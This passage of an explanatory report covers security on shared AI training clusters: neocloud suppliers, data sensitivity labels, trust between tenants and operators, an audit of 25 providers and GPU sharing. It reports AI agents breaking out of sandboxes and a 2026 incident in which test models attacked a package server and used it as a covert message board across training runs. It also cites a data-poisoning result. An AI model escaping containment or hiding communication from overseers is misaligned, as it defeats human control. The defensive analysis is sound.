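Google supplies Anthropic, has invested in it and competes with it, and both companies rent from SpaceX. Google is also a SpaceX shareholder, and its executive Donald Harrison has been on SpaceX's board since 2015, as Cape Fear Advisors note. These overlapping ties make it harder for a tenant to work out who might have an interest in its affairs, though they are not evidence that anyone has misused information.

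Anthropic has responded by building software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, so that it depends less on any one supplier. This protects it if a supplier withdraws capacity, but may make secrets harder to keep. A company needs a copy of a model's weights wherever it serves the model, so if it uses four operators instead of one, a thief could steal the weights from any of the four.

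Anthropic Direct is partly an attempt to rely less on competitors. Contractors will still run the buildings, but a contractor without a leading AI model has less reason to favour its own workloads or to want Anthropic's weights.

### Neoclouds

Neoclouds specialize in renting out accelerators, so they have the same advantage, and some have become large suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the company had committed up to $86 billion to two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, compared with $111 billion to Google's cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's.

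The main worry about neoclouds is whether they can deliver the capacity they promise. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that some of its providers rely on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. If that finance becomes scarce, the capacity may be late, cost more or never arrive. Nscale has promised only to use its best efforts to obtain financing. About $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment will end if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions like these or can be terminated.

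Musk predicted in October that many of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge, because lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He also rents out GPUs, so he would benefit if customers believed him, but Anthropic has warned of a similar danger.

A neocloud's finances also affect security. A customer may check a provider's staff and procedures before choosing it, but if a lender or competitor later takes over the business, the customer's data will be on machines run by an operator it never assessed. The Lambda condition also suggests that customers may have to trust a neocloud's landlord, because if the neocloud leases its facility, the landlord's staff may have some control over access to the building.

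Smaller customers of a neocloud usually share infrastructure with more companies and have less bargaining power than Anthropic to demand their own network or storage system.

### Public supercomputers

Some machines have many users because governments paid for them on that condition. For example, half the capacity of LUMI, a supercomputer that opened in Finland in 2022, belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint programme for supercomputers. The other half belongs to a group of European countries in proportion to what each contributed. Up to a fifth of the capacity is for companies. Researchers apply for part of EuroHPC's half by submitting proposals for expert review, while each country allocates its share through its own procedure. LUMI also runs climate simulations for Destination Earth, an EU programme involving several public agencies.

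These rules divide up computing time, not equipment. LUMI has one queue that assigns whole GPU nodes and another that lets jobs from different users run on the same node. A company with a small project in the second queue may therefore share more hardware with other users than Anthropic does at Colossus 1.

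## How do workloads on one cluster differ in sensitivity?

Workloads differ in how much harm a leak, an alteration or an outage would cause, and in which laws and contracts apply to them. They also differ in how much danger they pose to other workloads, and a job with no sensitive data can be the most dangerous one on the cluster. US defence agencies wrote rules decades ago for mixing data of different classification levels on one computer, and those rules still describe an operator's main options quite well.

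### What needs protection, and under which rules?

Security specialists distinguish three properties of an asset. Confidentiality means nobody reads it without permission, integrity means nobody alters it without permission, and availability means it is there when needed.

| Asset | What usually matters most | Main law or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model weights | Confidentiality, then integrity | Trade secret law, contract with the operator |
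| Training methods and code | Confidentiality for methods, integrity for code | Trade secret law, staff and supplier contracts |
| Licensed training data | Confidentiality | The licence |
| Personal training data | Confidentiality | Privacy laws, such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA |
| Health records | Confidentiality | In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA |
| Export-controlled data | Confidentiality, especially from foreign nationals | In the US, rules such as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
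| Classified material | Confidentiality | National security rules, and the government contract |
| Users' prompts | Confidentiality for the prompts, availability for the service | Privacy laws, the provider's terms |

Confidentiality dominates the table partly because its loss is permanent. Outages end, and an operator can restore a damaged file from a backup, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights.

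Integrity may deserve more attention than it gets. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that market forces already take care of availability and that confidentiality is getting more attention, while few people work on preventing tampering. It cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A tenant who could write to another tenant's training data would therefore need to change very little of it to plant such a behaviour, even without being able to read the weights.

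Prompts and answers can be valuable to a model's developer as well as private to its users. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, includes a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. An attacker could corrupt a model by tampering with its inputs, or train an imitation on its outputs.

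Suppose the hospital in the example cluster encrypts every patient record before uploading it and never gives the operator the key. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) explains that, under guidance from the US health department, the operator is still a "business associate", a company with its own legal duties under HIPAA. The hospital and the operator must sign an agreement to that effect. According to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services*, the same applies to a subcontractor that handles the records for the operator, so a neocloud that stores the hospital's files with another company needs an agreement with that company too.

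The rules for government data depend on its label. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that the government restricts even though it is not secret. According to Fisher Phillips' *New Cybersecurity Standards Will Impact Defense Contractors in November*, defence contractors that process CUI must meet the NIST standard SP 800-171 and undergo an assessment every three years. Some contracts accept a self-assessment, while others require an accredited outside assessor. A contractor that fine-tuned a model on CUI would have to show that the cluster it used met the standard.

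Classified material has stricter rules. A manual from the Defense Security Service (2018), which then supervised contractors' classified systems, always requires confidentiality, and requires integrity and availability when the contract calls for them. Some classified work can be done outside government buildings. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that the service's successor could authorise contractors' work at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret.

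Some operators give the whole machine a single rating. Idaho National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing* describes research clusters that the laboratory rates "moderate" on a federal scale of low, moderate and high. A single rating is simple to administer, but it imposes unnecessary controls on harmless jobs, and the cluster can't run jobs that need stricter ones.

### Why can low-sensitivity work be the more dangerous neighbour?

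People check sensitive work because they would be harmed if it went wrong. The company in the example cluster probably reviews the code that touches its weights and limits who can run it. Nobody has the same reason to check what the university's students download.

The number of downloads alone can make a large difference to the risk of downloading malicious code. Suppose one software package in 100,000 is malicious (an invented rate). The company rebuilds its software every month from 100 packages, so it downloads 1,200 a year and has about a 1% chance of getting at least one malicious package. If 60 students each download 300 packages a year, the university has about a 16% chance. The company's review should reduce its risk further.

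Shared supercomputers were developed to serve users like these students. *A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems* explains that these machines traditionally handled non-sensitive data, that users commonly work directly on the host operating system, and that operators trust them to some extent. This arrangement was reasonable when the machines held little worth stealing, but it becomes a problem when a hospital brings sensitive patient data.

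The US Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) defines a useful measure for this, the risk index, which is the gap between the least trusted user's authorisation and the most sensitive data on the system. Adding the university to a cluster that holds patient records widens the gap without adding any secrets, because the least trusted user is now a student running a downloaded script. Adding a second hospital with equally careful staff might increase the amount of sensitive data but not widen the gap much.

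Workloads at commercial providers can differ widely in sensitivity. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 25 providers in depth between April and July 2026. At some of these providers, they found weaknesses that exposed information belonging to banks, universities, AI laboratories and, in one case, the intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The agency's provider fixed the problem within a week, but until then the agency's security depended partly on the good behaviour of other customers, whom it had no say in choosing.

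### AI agents as untrusted workloads

The owner of an ordinary program can read its code before running it. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, often writes code during the task and runs it immediately. Even a careful owner whose agent uses only clean packages cannot assume that the agent will do only what the owner wants.

In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of its research environment and into another company's systems, apparently to get the answers to a test. Nanos and colleagues quote OpenAI's conclusion that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

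Operators usually run agents' code in a sandbox, an isolated workspace meant to contain the code's effects. Guo and Tomlinson note that this is common but warn that code may escape from a container or virtual machine and reach the host. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat, and their draft excludes experiments run by AI models from the enclaves that hold the most valuable weights.

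An agent is also hard to classify because it combines two workloads. The model may have secret weights, while the code it runs deserves no more trust than the students' scripts. If the company trains the model on programming tasks, the training run itself may generate large amounts of such code. Labelling the whole job "highly sensitive" and placing it on the best-protected nodes would put the untrusted code beside the weights. It is safer to run the model and the code it generates on separate nodes, with a narrow channel between them, although the extra traffic may slow training.

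### Four modes for mixed sensitivity

Each US defence mode is based on different assumptions about the people using the system. A clearance is an official finding that a person may see information up to a certain level, such as Secret. Formal access approval is a data owner's documented permission to see a particular category of information. Need to know means that a person's work requires the information.

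The definitions below come from the 1988 directive and the US Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2003). Newer policies have replaced both documents, but the distinctions are still useful. The last column applies them to training clusters.

| Mode | Clearance and access approval | Need to know | Equivalent on a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
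| Dedicated | Every user has both for all the data | Every user, for all the data | One project has the whole cluster, permanently or for a fixed period |
| System-high | Every user has clearance for all the data, and approval for any special categories | Each user, for some of the data | One company's cluster, where all users have passed the same checks and file permissions separate the projects |
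| Compartmented (or "partitioned") | Every user has clearance for the most restricted data, but approval only for some categories | Each user, for some of the data | The same company's cluster, but only named staff can reach the storage and nodes used for an unreleased model |
| Multilevel | Some users lack clearance for some of the data | Each user, for some of the data | Several customers on one cluster, such as the company, the hospital and the university |

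Each successive mode relies more on the machine to keep users from seeing data they shouldn't. If a file permission fails in dedicated mode, users see only what they were already entitled to see. In system-high mode, a colleague who has passed the same checks might see a file they don't need for their work. In multilevel mode, the same failure could show patient records to someone who hasn't passed those checks. The 1988 directive normally exempted systems that ran only in dedicated mode from its timetable for adding computer security features.

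A company may think it runs a system-high cluster when it actually runs a multilevel one. Passing a general background check when they joined the company does not give the intern and the hospital's researchers permission to see the same patient records. The cluster is system-high with respect to those records only if everyone with an account, including contractors, has permission to see them.

Commercial tenants also have no common scale of trust, unlike government departments. The defence scheme partly handles this by giving each item a level and a set of categories. One label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Suppose the company's weights are labelled (high, {weights}) and the hospital's records (high, {patients}). Neither label dominates the other, so there is no most trusted tenant whose staff could safely see everything.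 The cluster has to protect the company and the hospital from each other and from the university.

AI agents fit the scheme even less well. The directive's definition of "users" includes processes, so an agent would count as a user. But a clearance is a judgement about a person, and nobody has an equally well-tested way to vet a model. An agent often works with its owner's permissions, which in effect gives it the owner's clearance. A more cautious operator would treat it as an uncleared user, which would make the cluster multilevel even if every human on it had full clearance.

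### How sensitivity spreads

The labels on a job's inputs are also a starting point for labelling its outputs. The cautious rule is to give each output the highest level of any input and the categories of all the inputs. Suppose the company licenses a confidential model to the hospital, which fine-tunes it on patient records. The new checkpoint would be labelled (high, {weights, patients}). The hospital couldn't publish it without the company's consent, and couldn't simply send it back to the company either, because the checkpoint might reveal something about the patients.

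The second restriction exists because models can memorise parts of their training data. Someone might be able to recover a patient's details from the weights even though no file contains them in readable form. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it is hard to prove that a model has not memorised or leaked sensitive information, so finding no obvious leak is not enough to lift the restriction.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) applied this reasoning to genetic data in *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), which prohibits researchers from sharing generative models, or their parameters, that they have trained on human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories. NIH describes the ban as a temporary pause and acknowledges that researchers have developed techniques to reduce leakage. While the pause lasts,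 a checkpoint trained on such data needs much the same care as the data, even if it is stored in a "models" directory that many people can read.

For other data, it is often less clear which restrictions carry over to checkpoints. A licence may permit training without mentioning checkpoints, and a model that only sorts images into ten groups will probably reveal less about its training data than one that writes text. The data's owner and the cluster's operator need to agree in advance which restrictions apply.

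Storage and logs can also inherit restrictions. Under the 1988 directive, a disk keeps the label of the most sensitive information it has ever held until someone erases the disk by an approved method or the information is declassified. Unless the system can reliably label its own output, everything it produces gets the highest label of the data it handles until an authorised person reviews the output. For the hospital's job, this rule would cover error messages, which can easily contain a line from a patient's record, and any sample answers that engineers save to check the model's progress.

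Security measures can create more sensitive data. Guo and Tomlinson observe that operators often have to log users' requests and a model's responses for auditing. They also call for records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Both help to detect misuse, but the logs hold another copy of whatever users typed, and an intruder can use the tracing records to find valuable files.

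Information that is harmless on its own can also become sensitive when combined with other information. The CNSS glossary calls this data aggregation. For example, a competitor might learn how the company trains its models from six months of job sizes, start times and failures, even though one job's start time reveals little.

If every derived file kept the strictest label permanently, much of the cluster's storage would gradually become restricted, and people would start to ignore the labels. Operators therefore need a way to lower a label, such as a human review or a test for memorised records. Human review is slow for large outputs and may be impossible for a model's weights, since nobody can read them line by line.

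### Citadel, a working example

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee runs Frontier, a supercomputer for open science with 9,856 nodes. A framework called Citadel lets researchers use the same nodes for health records and other protected data. The laboratory first built a prototype for the Million Veteran Program, a US Department of Veterans Affairs study of genetic and health data from more than a million people.

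*NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021), from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, explains that software can strip names and addresses from structured records, but no tool could do so reliably for doctors' free-form notes. The notes therefore had to stay in a protected environment, which the supercomputer did not provide before Citadel.

*Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* (Fuson, 2023) describes three security zones at the facility. The "open" zone has its own computers and file systems. The "moderate" zone serves Frontier's ordinary users, and the "enhanced" zone is for data under HIPAA or ITAR. The enhanced zone has separate login nodes, storage and data transfer servers, but borrows its computing nodes from Frontier.

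A Citadel job goes through these steps, according to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, the facility's user guide:

1. The researcher connects from a pre-approved network address, with two-factor authentication, to a login node reserved for protected work. A person on three protected projects has three usernames and three home directories.
2. The researcher submits the job to a special queue.
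3. The assigned nodes restart with a system image that restricts connections and gives access only to Arx, the protected file system.
4. The job runs without internet access.
5. The nodes restart again before anyone else can use them.

The second restart wipes any data left in memory. Protected projects are also separate from one another, so records from a Veterans Affairs project do not mix with those from a project for Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes.

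Under the defence modes, Frontier as a whole is a multilevel system because it handles patient records and open research at the same time. However, each node runs one project at a time and is cleaned between projects. The 1988 directive calls this "periods processing". A period begins with a secure start and ends when the operator has purged the sensitive data.

The main benefit is scale. OLCF's *Arx2 Storage System Gets a Powerful Upgrade* (2025) reports that any Frontier node can run in protected mode, so the facility does not need a small, separate cluster for health data. In December 2025 the facility had two projects using patient data, the veterans' study and a National Cancer Institute collaboration that trains language models to classify pathology reports. It would be hard to justify a machine of Frontier's size for those two projects alone. They did need separate storage, which grew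 from 18 to 32 petabytes in 2025, partly with disks from a retired system.

The protection makes work less convenient for researchers. Restarts delay each job slightly, and code that normally downloads packages will not build inside Citadel. If a team cannot change its code, the facility may set up a partner project on the ordinary side of Frontier. The team builds its software there in a directory that Citadel can read but not write to, so patient data cannot leave by that route. This protects confidentiality better than integrity, because a bad package downloaded on the ordinary side could still end up running next to the records, but it would have no internet connection through which to send them out.

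Before approving Citadel, the laboratory had security professionals try to attack it, and an outside body accredited the framework. Almost all public information about it comes from Oak Ridge, and is stronger evidence that researchers can work this way than that the separation would stop a determined attacker. Protected and ordinary jobs also use the same hardware and batch system, and a restart would not remove malicious code from a node's firmware, though ordinary users shouldn't have the rights to put it there. Administrators are harder to exclude because, although the current file system, Arx2, encrypts its data and relies on an external system to manage the keys, a job has to decrypt the records to use them. *Secure HPC* says that limiting who may log in to such systems does not generally solve this problem, because administrators "basically have full access".

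## Whom does each party have to trust?

Every tenant on a shared cluster has to trust the operator, the other tenants, and the companies that made the hardware and software. The operator has to trust its tenants not to attack it, and teams within one tenant have to trust each other in much the same way. Tenants depend most on the operator, because it manages the boundaries between tenants and can access what is behind them.

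A trust assumption can rest on a mechanism, a contract or reputation. A mechanism, such as encryption or a virtual machine, makes misbehaviour technically difficult. A contract lets the victim claim compensation afterwards. Reputation works because a company that betrays its customers will lose business if they find out. Contracts and reputation protect better against outages than against theft of model weights, because customers notice an outage but may not notice that someone has copied their weights.

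### Trust on the example cluster

The company, the hospital and the university group on the 64-node cluster rely on these assumptions, among others:

| Who trusts whom | What has to be true | What would make it false | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trusts the operator | Administrators leave the checkpoints alone and keep their own credentials safe | A dishonest employee, or an intruder with an administrator's key | Contract and reputation |
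| The operator trusts the university group | Students don't attack the servers or the management systems | A malicious download or a stolen password | Mechanisms, backed by the terms of use |
| The hospital trusts the university group | The students' code can't reach the patient records | Malicious code combined with a gap in the boundary | Mechanisms that the operator runs |
| The hospital's researchers trust its intern | The intern's script reads only the files it needs | A shared account or a careless file permission | File permissions and staff rules |
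| Everyone trusts the suppliers | Chips, firmware and software have no hidden backdoors, and suppliers fix flaws quickly | A tampered part, or a flaw that nobody has fixed | Mostly reputation |

The hospital has no contract with the university, and may not have known who the other tenants would be when it signed up. It relies on the operator to screen tenants, set up the boundary between them and notice if the boundary fails, so it mainly has to trust the operator's competence. The company also needs the operator's administrators to be honest, which is harder to check.

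### What do operators promise?

CoreWeave, a large neocloud, has included redacted copies of two customer contracts in its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers a range of cloud services, and its May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers only bare metal.

Both contracts restrict CoreWeave's access to the customer's data, but the OpenAI contract is stricter. CoreWeave may use Meta's data as needed to provide the service. It may access OpenAI's data only to comply with the law, and must notify OpenAI in writing first. CoreWeave may also use statistics about Meta's activity for any internal business purpose, as long as they don't identify Meta. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may collect only figures about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and the share of capacity in use.

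OpenAI is allowed to try to break into CoreWeave's systems to test them, provided that it hands over the results. This lets OpenAI check some of CoreWeave's defences, but it can't show whether an employee is honest. The Meta contract partly covers the risk that a neocloud changes hands by letting either party end the contract if one of its direct competitors buys the other party.

Smaller customers, such as the hospital, will probably have to accept the operator's standard terms.

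A promise not to look at a tenant's data also does not protect against someone who steals the operator's credentials. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave administrator rights on every server.

### What do operators need from tenants?

Guo and Tomlinson warn that tenants may run malicious code, take resources that others need, or deliberately disturb a data centre's power and cooling. An operator can screen customers, but it can't inspect everything they run, and a respectable customer may have an intruder in its systems. Operators therefore rely mainly on mechanisms that contain tenants.

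Contracts can also limit how quickly an operator may act against a dangerous tenant. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service at its own discretion to protect its network's security. The OpenAI contract allows suspension for a narrower set of reasons, such as legal orders, agreed maintenance, unpaid bills and events outside CoreWeave's control. If OpenAI broke the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave could make OpenAI cover third-party claims but could not end the contract.

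These terms protect OpenAI from losing capacity in the middle of a training run. But if an intruder took over some of OpenAI's machines and used them to attack others, CoreWeave might need OpenAI's agreement before it could cut those machines off. Until then, other customers would depend more on the technical boundaries.

### The least careful neighbour

A shared component exposes every tenant to the least careful one. If a tenant has 20 neighbours, each with an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

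In practice, some neighbours are more careful than others. If 19 neighbours each have a 0.5% risk of being compromised and one has a 20% risk, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 27%. Halving the risk of all 19 careful neighbours would only reduce this to 24%, but removing the careless one would reduce it to 9%. Tenants can't remove a careless neighbour themselves, because only the operator decides who uses the cluster.

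The calculation leaves out whether the isolation boundary holds after a neighbour is compromised. Suppose an attacker who controls one of the original 20 neighbours has a one in ten chance of getting through the boundary. If these chances are also independent, the yearly risk to the tenant falls from 33% to about 4%. Without any boundary, halving the number of neighbours would leave a risk of 18%. A good boundary therefore reduces the risk more than a moderate cut in the number of neighbours does.

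The risks within each set are unlikely to be fully independent of one another. If all 20 neighbours use the same vulnerable software, an attacker may compromise many of them in the same week. One configuration mistake can also remove the boundary for everyone, so the one in ten chance no longer applies separately to each neighbour and any compromised tenant can get through.

The number of neighbours may also be wrong, because some customers resell their capacity. Nanos and colleagues could see the "tenants of tenants" in one provider's monitoring data. The calculation also excludes attackers who rent a place on the cluster themselves, for whom the chance of compromise is 100% from the first day.

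### Teams inside one company

Companies usually assume that sharing a cluster with their own teams is safer than sharing it with outsiders. NVIDIA makes this assumption in its advice for Run:ai, its software for sharing GPUs. Its *Overview* classes internal departments as "trusted" tenants and external organisations as "untrusted".

Untrusted tenants each get their own cluster under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers (packaged programs that share a server's operating system). Trusted tenants can share a cluster, separated by namespaces, which are named divisions of the cluster to which administrators can attach access rules and quotas. NVIDIA calls this separation "soft isolation" and notes that teams still share some services.

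It is reasonable to trust colleagues' motives, because they rarely want to steal from each other and their shared employer can discipline them. But the code they run, such as a script an intern downloaded, may still be untrustworthy.

AI agents make the label even less reliable. Guo and Tomlinson class them as insiders because they act autonomously. The incident at OpenAI in 2026, in which models escaped from a research environment, shows what this can mean for internal teams. Nanos and colleagues trace it to a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes in which agents worked:

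- On 8 May, an agent that wanted internet access attacked the server and found that it could write files there.
- On 12 May, a second agent found the first one's file and added its own. Other agents then began to use the server as a message board.
- On 11 June, OpenAI started training a new model. By 26 June, that model had found a way to run its own code on the server.
- On 4 July, OpenAI discovered the activity, fixed the flaws and cleared the messages. Four days later, the agents had a new message board.

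This all began inside one company, on a service that ordinary jobs needed. Agents in one training run left information that helped agents in a later run, which an isolation boundary between the two runs should have prevented. Under NVIDIA's scheme, both runs would probably have counted as trusted.

### Suppliers

Tenants and operators depend on companies whose products they can't fully inspect. Even an honest supplier can cause harm. Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building AI models, that used a malicious package called torchtriton. They also warn that the rush for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain.

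Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and later return wrong results without any error message, which can spoil a training run. Google looks for such chips with software checks and hardware screening, so an operator can rely partly on its own checks instead of trusting the manufacturer to catch defects. A deliberate backdoor is harder to find because its designer would have tried to make it pass the same checks.

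When a supplier fixes a flaw, tenants still need the operator to install the fix. NVIDIA runs a programme that tells members about some flaws before they are public, so they can prepare. But Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the neoclouds they tested automatically watched for security announcements. The others mostly updated their systems on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Until a provider installs the fix, anyone can use the public description of the flaw to attack that provider.

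Systems designed for trusted operators now serve unrelated customers with valuable workloads, according to a report by the security company Lava Labs, summarised in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. The report also lists poor transparency among providers as one of its ten main risks. This lack of transparency makes it hard for customers to judge how well a provider has adapted to the change in use.

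### SemiAnalysis's audit of 25 providers

The audit by Nanos and colleagues offers some evidence on how well these assumptions hold. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it on 30 August 2026 as part of the work for ClusterMAX, its rating of neoclouds. The tests covered 32 clusters at the 25 providers.

The auditors worked from a customer's position. They compared the provider's software with the oldest versions that have no known serious flaws, and checked how the provider had configured its networks, storage and management tools. They also interviewed providers and customers about designs that a tenant can't see. They looked only for types of flaw that were already public, some for more than three years. When they found one, they told the provider how to reproduce and fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. By the time of publication, the auditors had checked each fix or had the provider's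 written confirmation.

They found four main kinds of failure:

- They could see information about other tenants through badly configured networks, storage or monitoring dashboards.
- They could escape from a container or virtual machine and gain administrator rights on the server underneath.
- They could read other tenants' data, including data from services that answered requests from the public.
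- At one provider, they could run their own code in another tenant's environment. They demonstrated this between two tenants that they controlled.

The exposed customers included telecoms companies and research institutes as well as the intelligence agency. The auditors put much of the blame on designs in which a single mistake exposes every tenant. A provider with several layers of protection could make the same mistake and suffer much less damage.

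Reputation was an unreliable guide. SemiAnalysis rates Microsoft's Azure "Gold", yet one Azure environment ran a driver older than the recommended minimum, while another passed every version check shown. Concern for reputation can also lead a provider to hide problems. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a finding because it might damage the brand. In the latest round, when some providers were slow or hostile, the auditors told those providers' customers and investors about the flaws, and report that this worked every time. Reputation seems to help most when someone independent can test a provider and publish the results.

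The audit found serious failures at real providers, but it doesn't show how common they were. Nanos and colleagues leave most of the failing providers unnamed and don't report how many of the 25 had each flaw. The providers also supplied the test clusters. One said it had rushed to hand over its cluster before finishing the usual preparation, so the machines it rents to paying customers may have been safer. On the other hand, an attacker could use flaws that are not yet public. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research about the industry it rates.

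### Why do frontier laboratories take bare metal?

Nanos and colleagues say failures like these are why frontier laboratories, the developers of the most advanced models, rent bare metal. The laboratories also insist on "zero-trust" policies and generally give the operator read-only access to systems. Guo and Tomlinson define zero trust as requiring every user, device and program to keep proving that it is entitled to access, even if it is already inside the network.

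A tenant in a virtual machine has to trust whoever controls the hypervisor, the operator's software for dividing up the server, because that party can ordinarily read the virtual machine's memory. Bare metal has no hypervisor, and the laboratory installs its own operating system and decides who can log in. It no longer relies on the operator's containers, virtual machines or shared scheduling software, where some of the worst failures in the audit occurred.

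The audit doesn't name the laboratories, but CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI partly fits the description. It covers bare metal and makes OpenAI responsible for everything it installs. But CoreWeave's technicians still repair the machines, so they have physical access to them. Read-only access prevents the operator's staff from altering a system, but they could still copy anything they can read.

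Giving the tenant more control creates a new problem for the operator. A hypervisor also stops the tenant from directly reaching the server's firmware and network card. A bare-metal tenant is the server's administrator, so the operator can't rely on any protection that an administrator can switch off. It has to enforce the separation between tenants in places they can't reach, such as the network switches, and clean every machine thoroughly between customers.

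Many providers use NVIDIA's BlueField network cards to keep tenants' traffic apart. Each card contains a small computer with its own processor and operating system, and by default the server's administrator has trusted access to it. This makes sense if the administrator works for the operator, but on bare metal the administrator is the tenant that the card is supposed to restrict. Operators can choose a stricter setting that blocks this access. In initial checks at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where the tenant could still reach the card's internal computer.

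As with firmware, reinstalling the server's operating system does not remove changes to the card's software. If the university's students had bare metal, something they downloaded could alter a card that the company later receives. With bare metal, the company therefore needs to trust the operator's software less while it has the machine, but it needs to place more trust in earlier tenants and in the operator to clean the machine between tenants.

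### Who is responsible for what?

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson describes a three-way "trust dilemma". Tenants and users need their applications and data to stay private. Model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms from sabotage. Operators need to protect the data centre from malicious code and from attacks by tenants.

One organisation can have more than one of these roles. The company in the example is both a tenant and a model owner. If it licensed a confidential model to the hospital for fine-tuning, the hospital would be the tenant and the company the model owner. The company would then have to trust the hospital as well as the operator, even if it had no servers on the cluster.

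The draft sets out what each party needs to protect, but doesn't formally assign each security task to one of them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), reads it as a model of shared responsibility in which operators handle most of the measures. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expects it could still matter to them because earlier NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts.

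Some providers publish how they divide responsibilities with their customers. The neocloud Nscale's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the building, the network and the GPUs to Nscale, and training data, access controls and customers' legal compliance to the customers. They share responsibility for encrypting data in transit and responding to incidents. But the document covers only Nscale's ready-made AI services. Customers who rent computing, networking or storage directly, as a company training its own model might, have to ask the helpdesk which responsibilities are theirs. A document like this also can't remove a provider's legal duties, such as those under HIPAA.

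Stein (2025) argues in *Who's Responsible for AI?* that neocloud contracts often blur responsibility and that most shift risk to the customer. Stein cites no particular contracts, but CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI provides some support. It makes OpenAI "solely responsible" for securing its environment and data unless CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching agreed security standards. If an attacker used an unknown firmware flaw and CoreWeave had met those standards, OpenAI would apparently bear the loss. The public copy leaves out the standards and the limit on damages.

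The Meta contract also limits what CoreWeave would have to pay. It sets no cap on damages for a breach of confidentiality, but it caps damages for breaches of the privacy and security sections and does not count these as breaches of confidentiality. A leak caused by poor security could therefore cost CoreWeave much less than Meta lost. The contract allocates this risk clearly, so it supports Stein's point about who bears the risk better than the point about blurring.

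Responsibility is more likely to become unclear when several companies are involved. *The SLA Mismatch at the Center of the Neocloud Model*, by Parametrix, an insurer that covers such risks, explains that a neocloud often has one contract with the data centre's operator and another with its customer. The first deals mainly with power and cooling, and the second with whether the GPUs, storage and network are working. BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* describes a similar split in leases, where the landlord is responsible for the building and core infrastructure and the tenant for its own servers and models.

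Suppose the hospital rents from a neocloud that leases its building, and an intruder gets past the landlord's guards and takes a disk. The hospital would normally have to claim against the neocloud, which could then claim against the landlord under a separate contract with different limits. If the neocloud had met its own security standards, the hospital might recover nothing, even though the landlord was at fault.

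## Can two tenants safely share an accelerator or a server?

Two tenants on one server are safest when each has its own accelerators and its own virtual machine. Even then, one tenant might learn something about the other from timing. Sharing a single accelerator is riskier and suits people who already trust each other, such as students in one research group. Tenants with valuable model weights or patient records can avoid most of these risks by taking whole servers, which large training jobs need anyway.

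### Six ways to divide a server

Each method of dividing a server leaves tenants sharing some components, which may include the accelerator's memory and caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), the driver through which the operating system controls the accelerator, and the kernel, the core of the operating system. The table runs from the weakest separation to the strongest, and its first four rows assume that tenants run in containers.

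| Method | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the accelerator | Accelerator memory and caches, driver, kernel | Everything on the accelerator, possibly the whole server |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | A share of the computing units | Accelerator memory and caches, driver, kernel | The same, and one program's error may disturb the others |
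| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Computing units, accelerator memory and most cache | Driver, kernel, some small hardware parts | Timing information, or the whole server if the driver or kernel fails |
| Whole accelerator in a container | The accelerator | Driver, kernel, the server's main memory and internal links | Every container on the server |
| Whole accelerator in a virtual machine | The accelerator, driver and kernel | Hypervisor, memory hardware, internal links | Timing information, or every virtual machine if the hypervisor fails |
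| Whole server | Everything inside the server | Networks, storage, management systems | Data outside the server, and anything an earlier tenant left behind |

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole accelerator. Its memory can hold data from all of them at once, and only the driver's records of which program may use which part of the memory keep them apart. A guide to shared GPUs by the software company Red Hat recommends this method for development and short bursts of work, and warns that operators cannot guarantee full isolation.

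MPS runs programs at the same time and gives each a percentage of the computing units. Li, Patel and colleagues (2022) explain in *MISO* that the programs still share memory and cache. MPS therefore gives an operator more control over speed than time-slicing, but protects secrets little better.

### Memory corruption on shared GPUs

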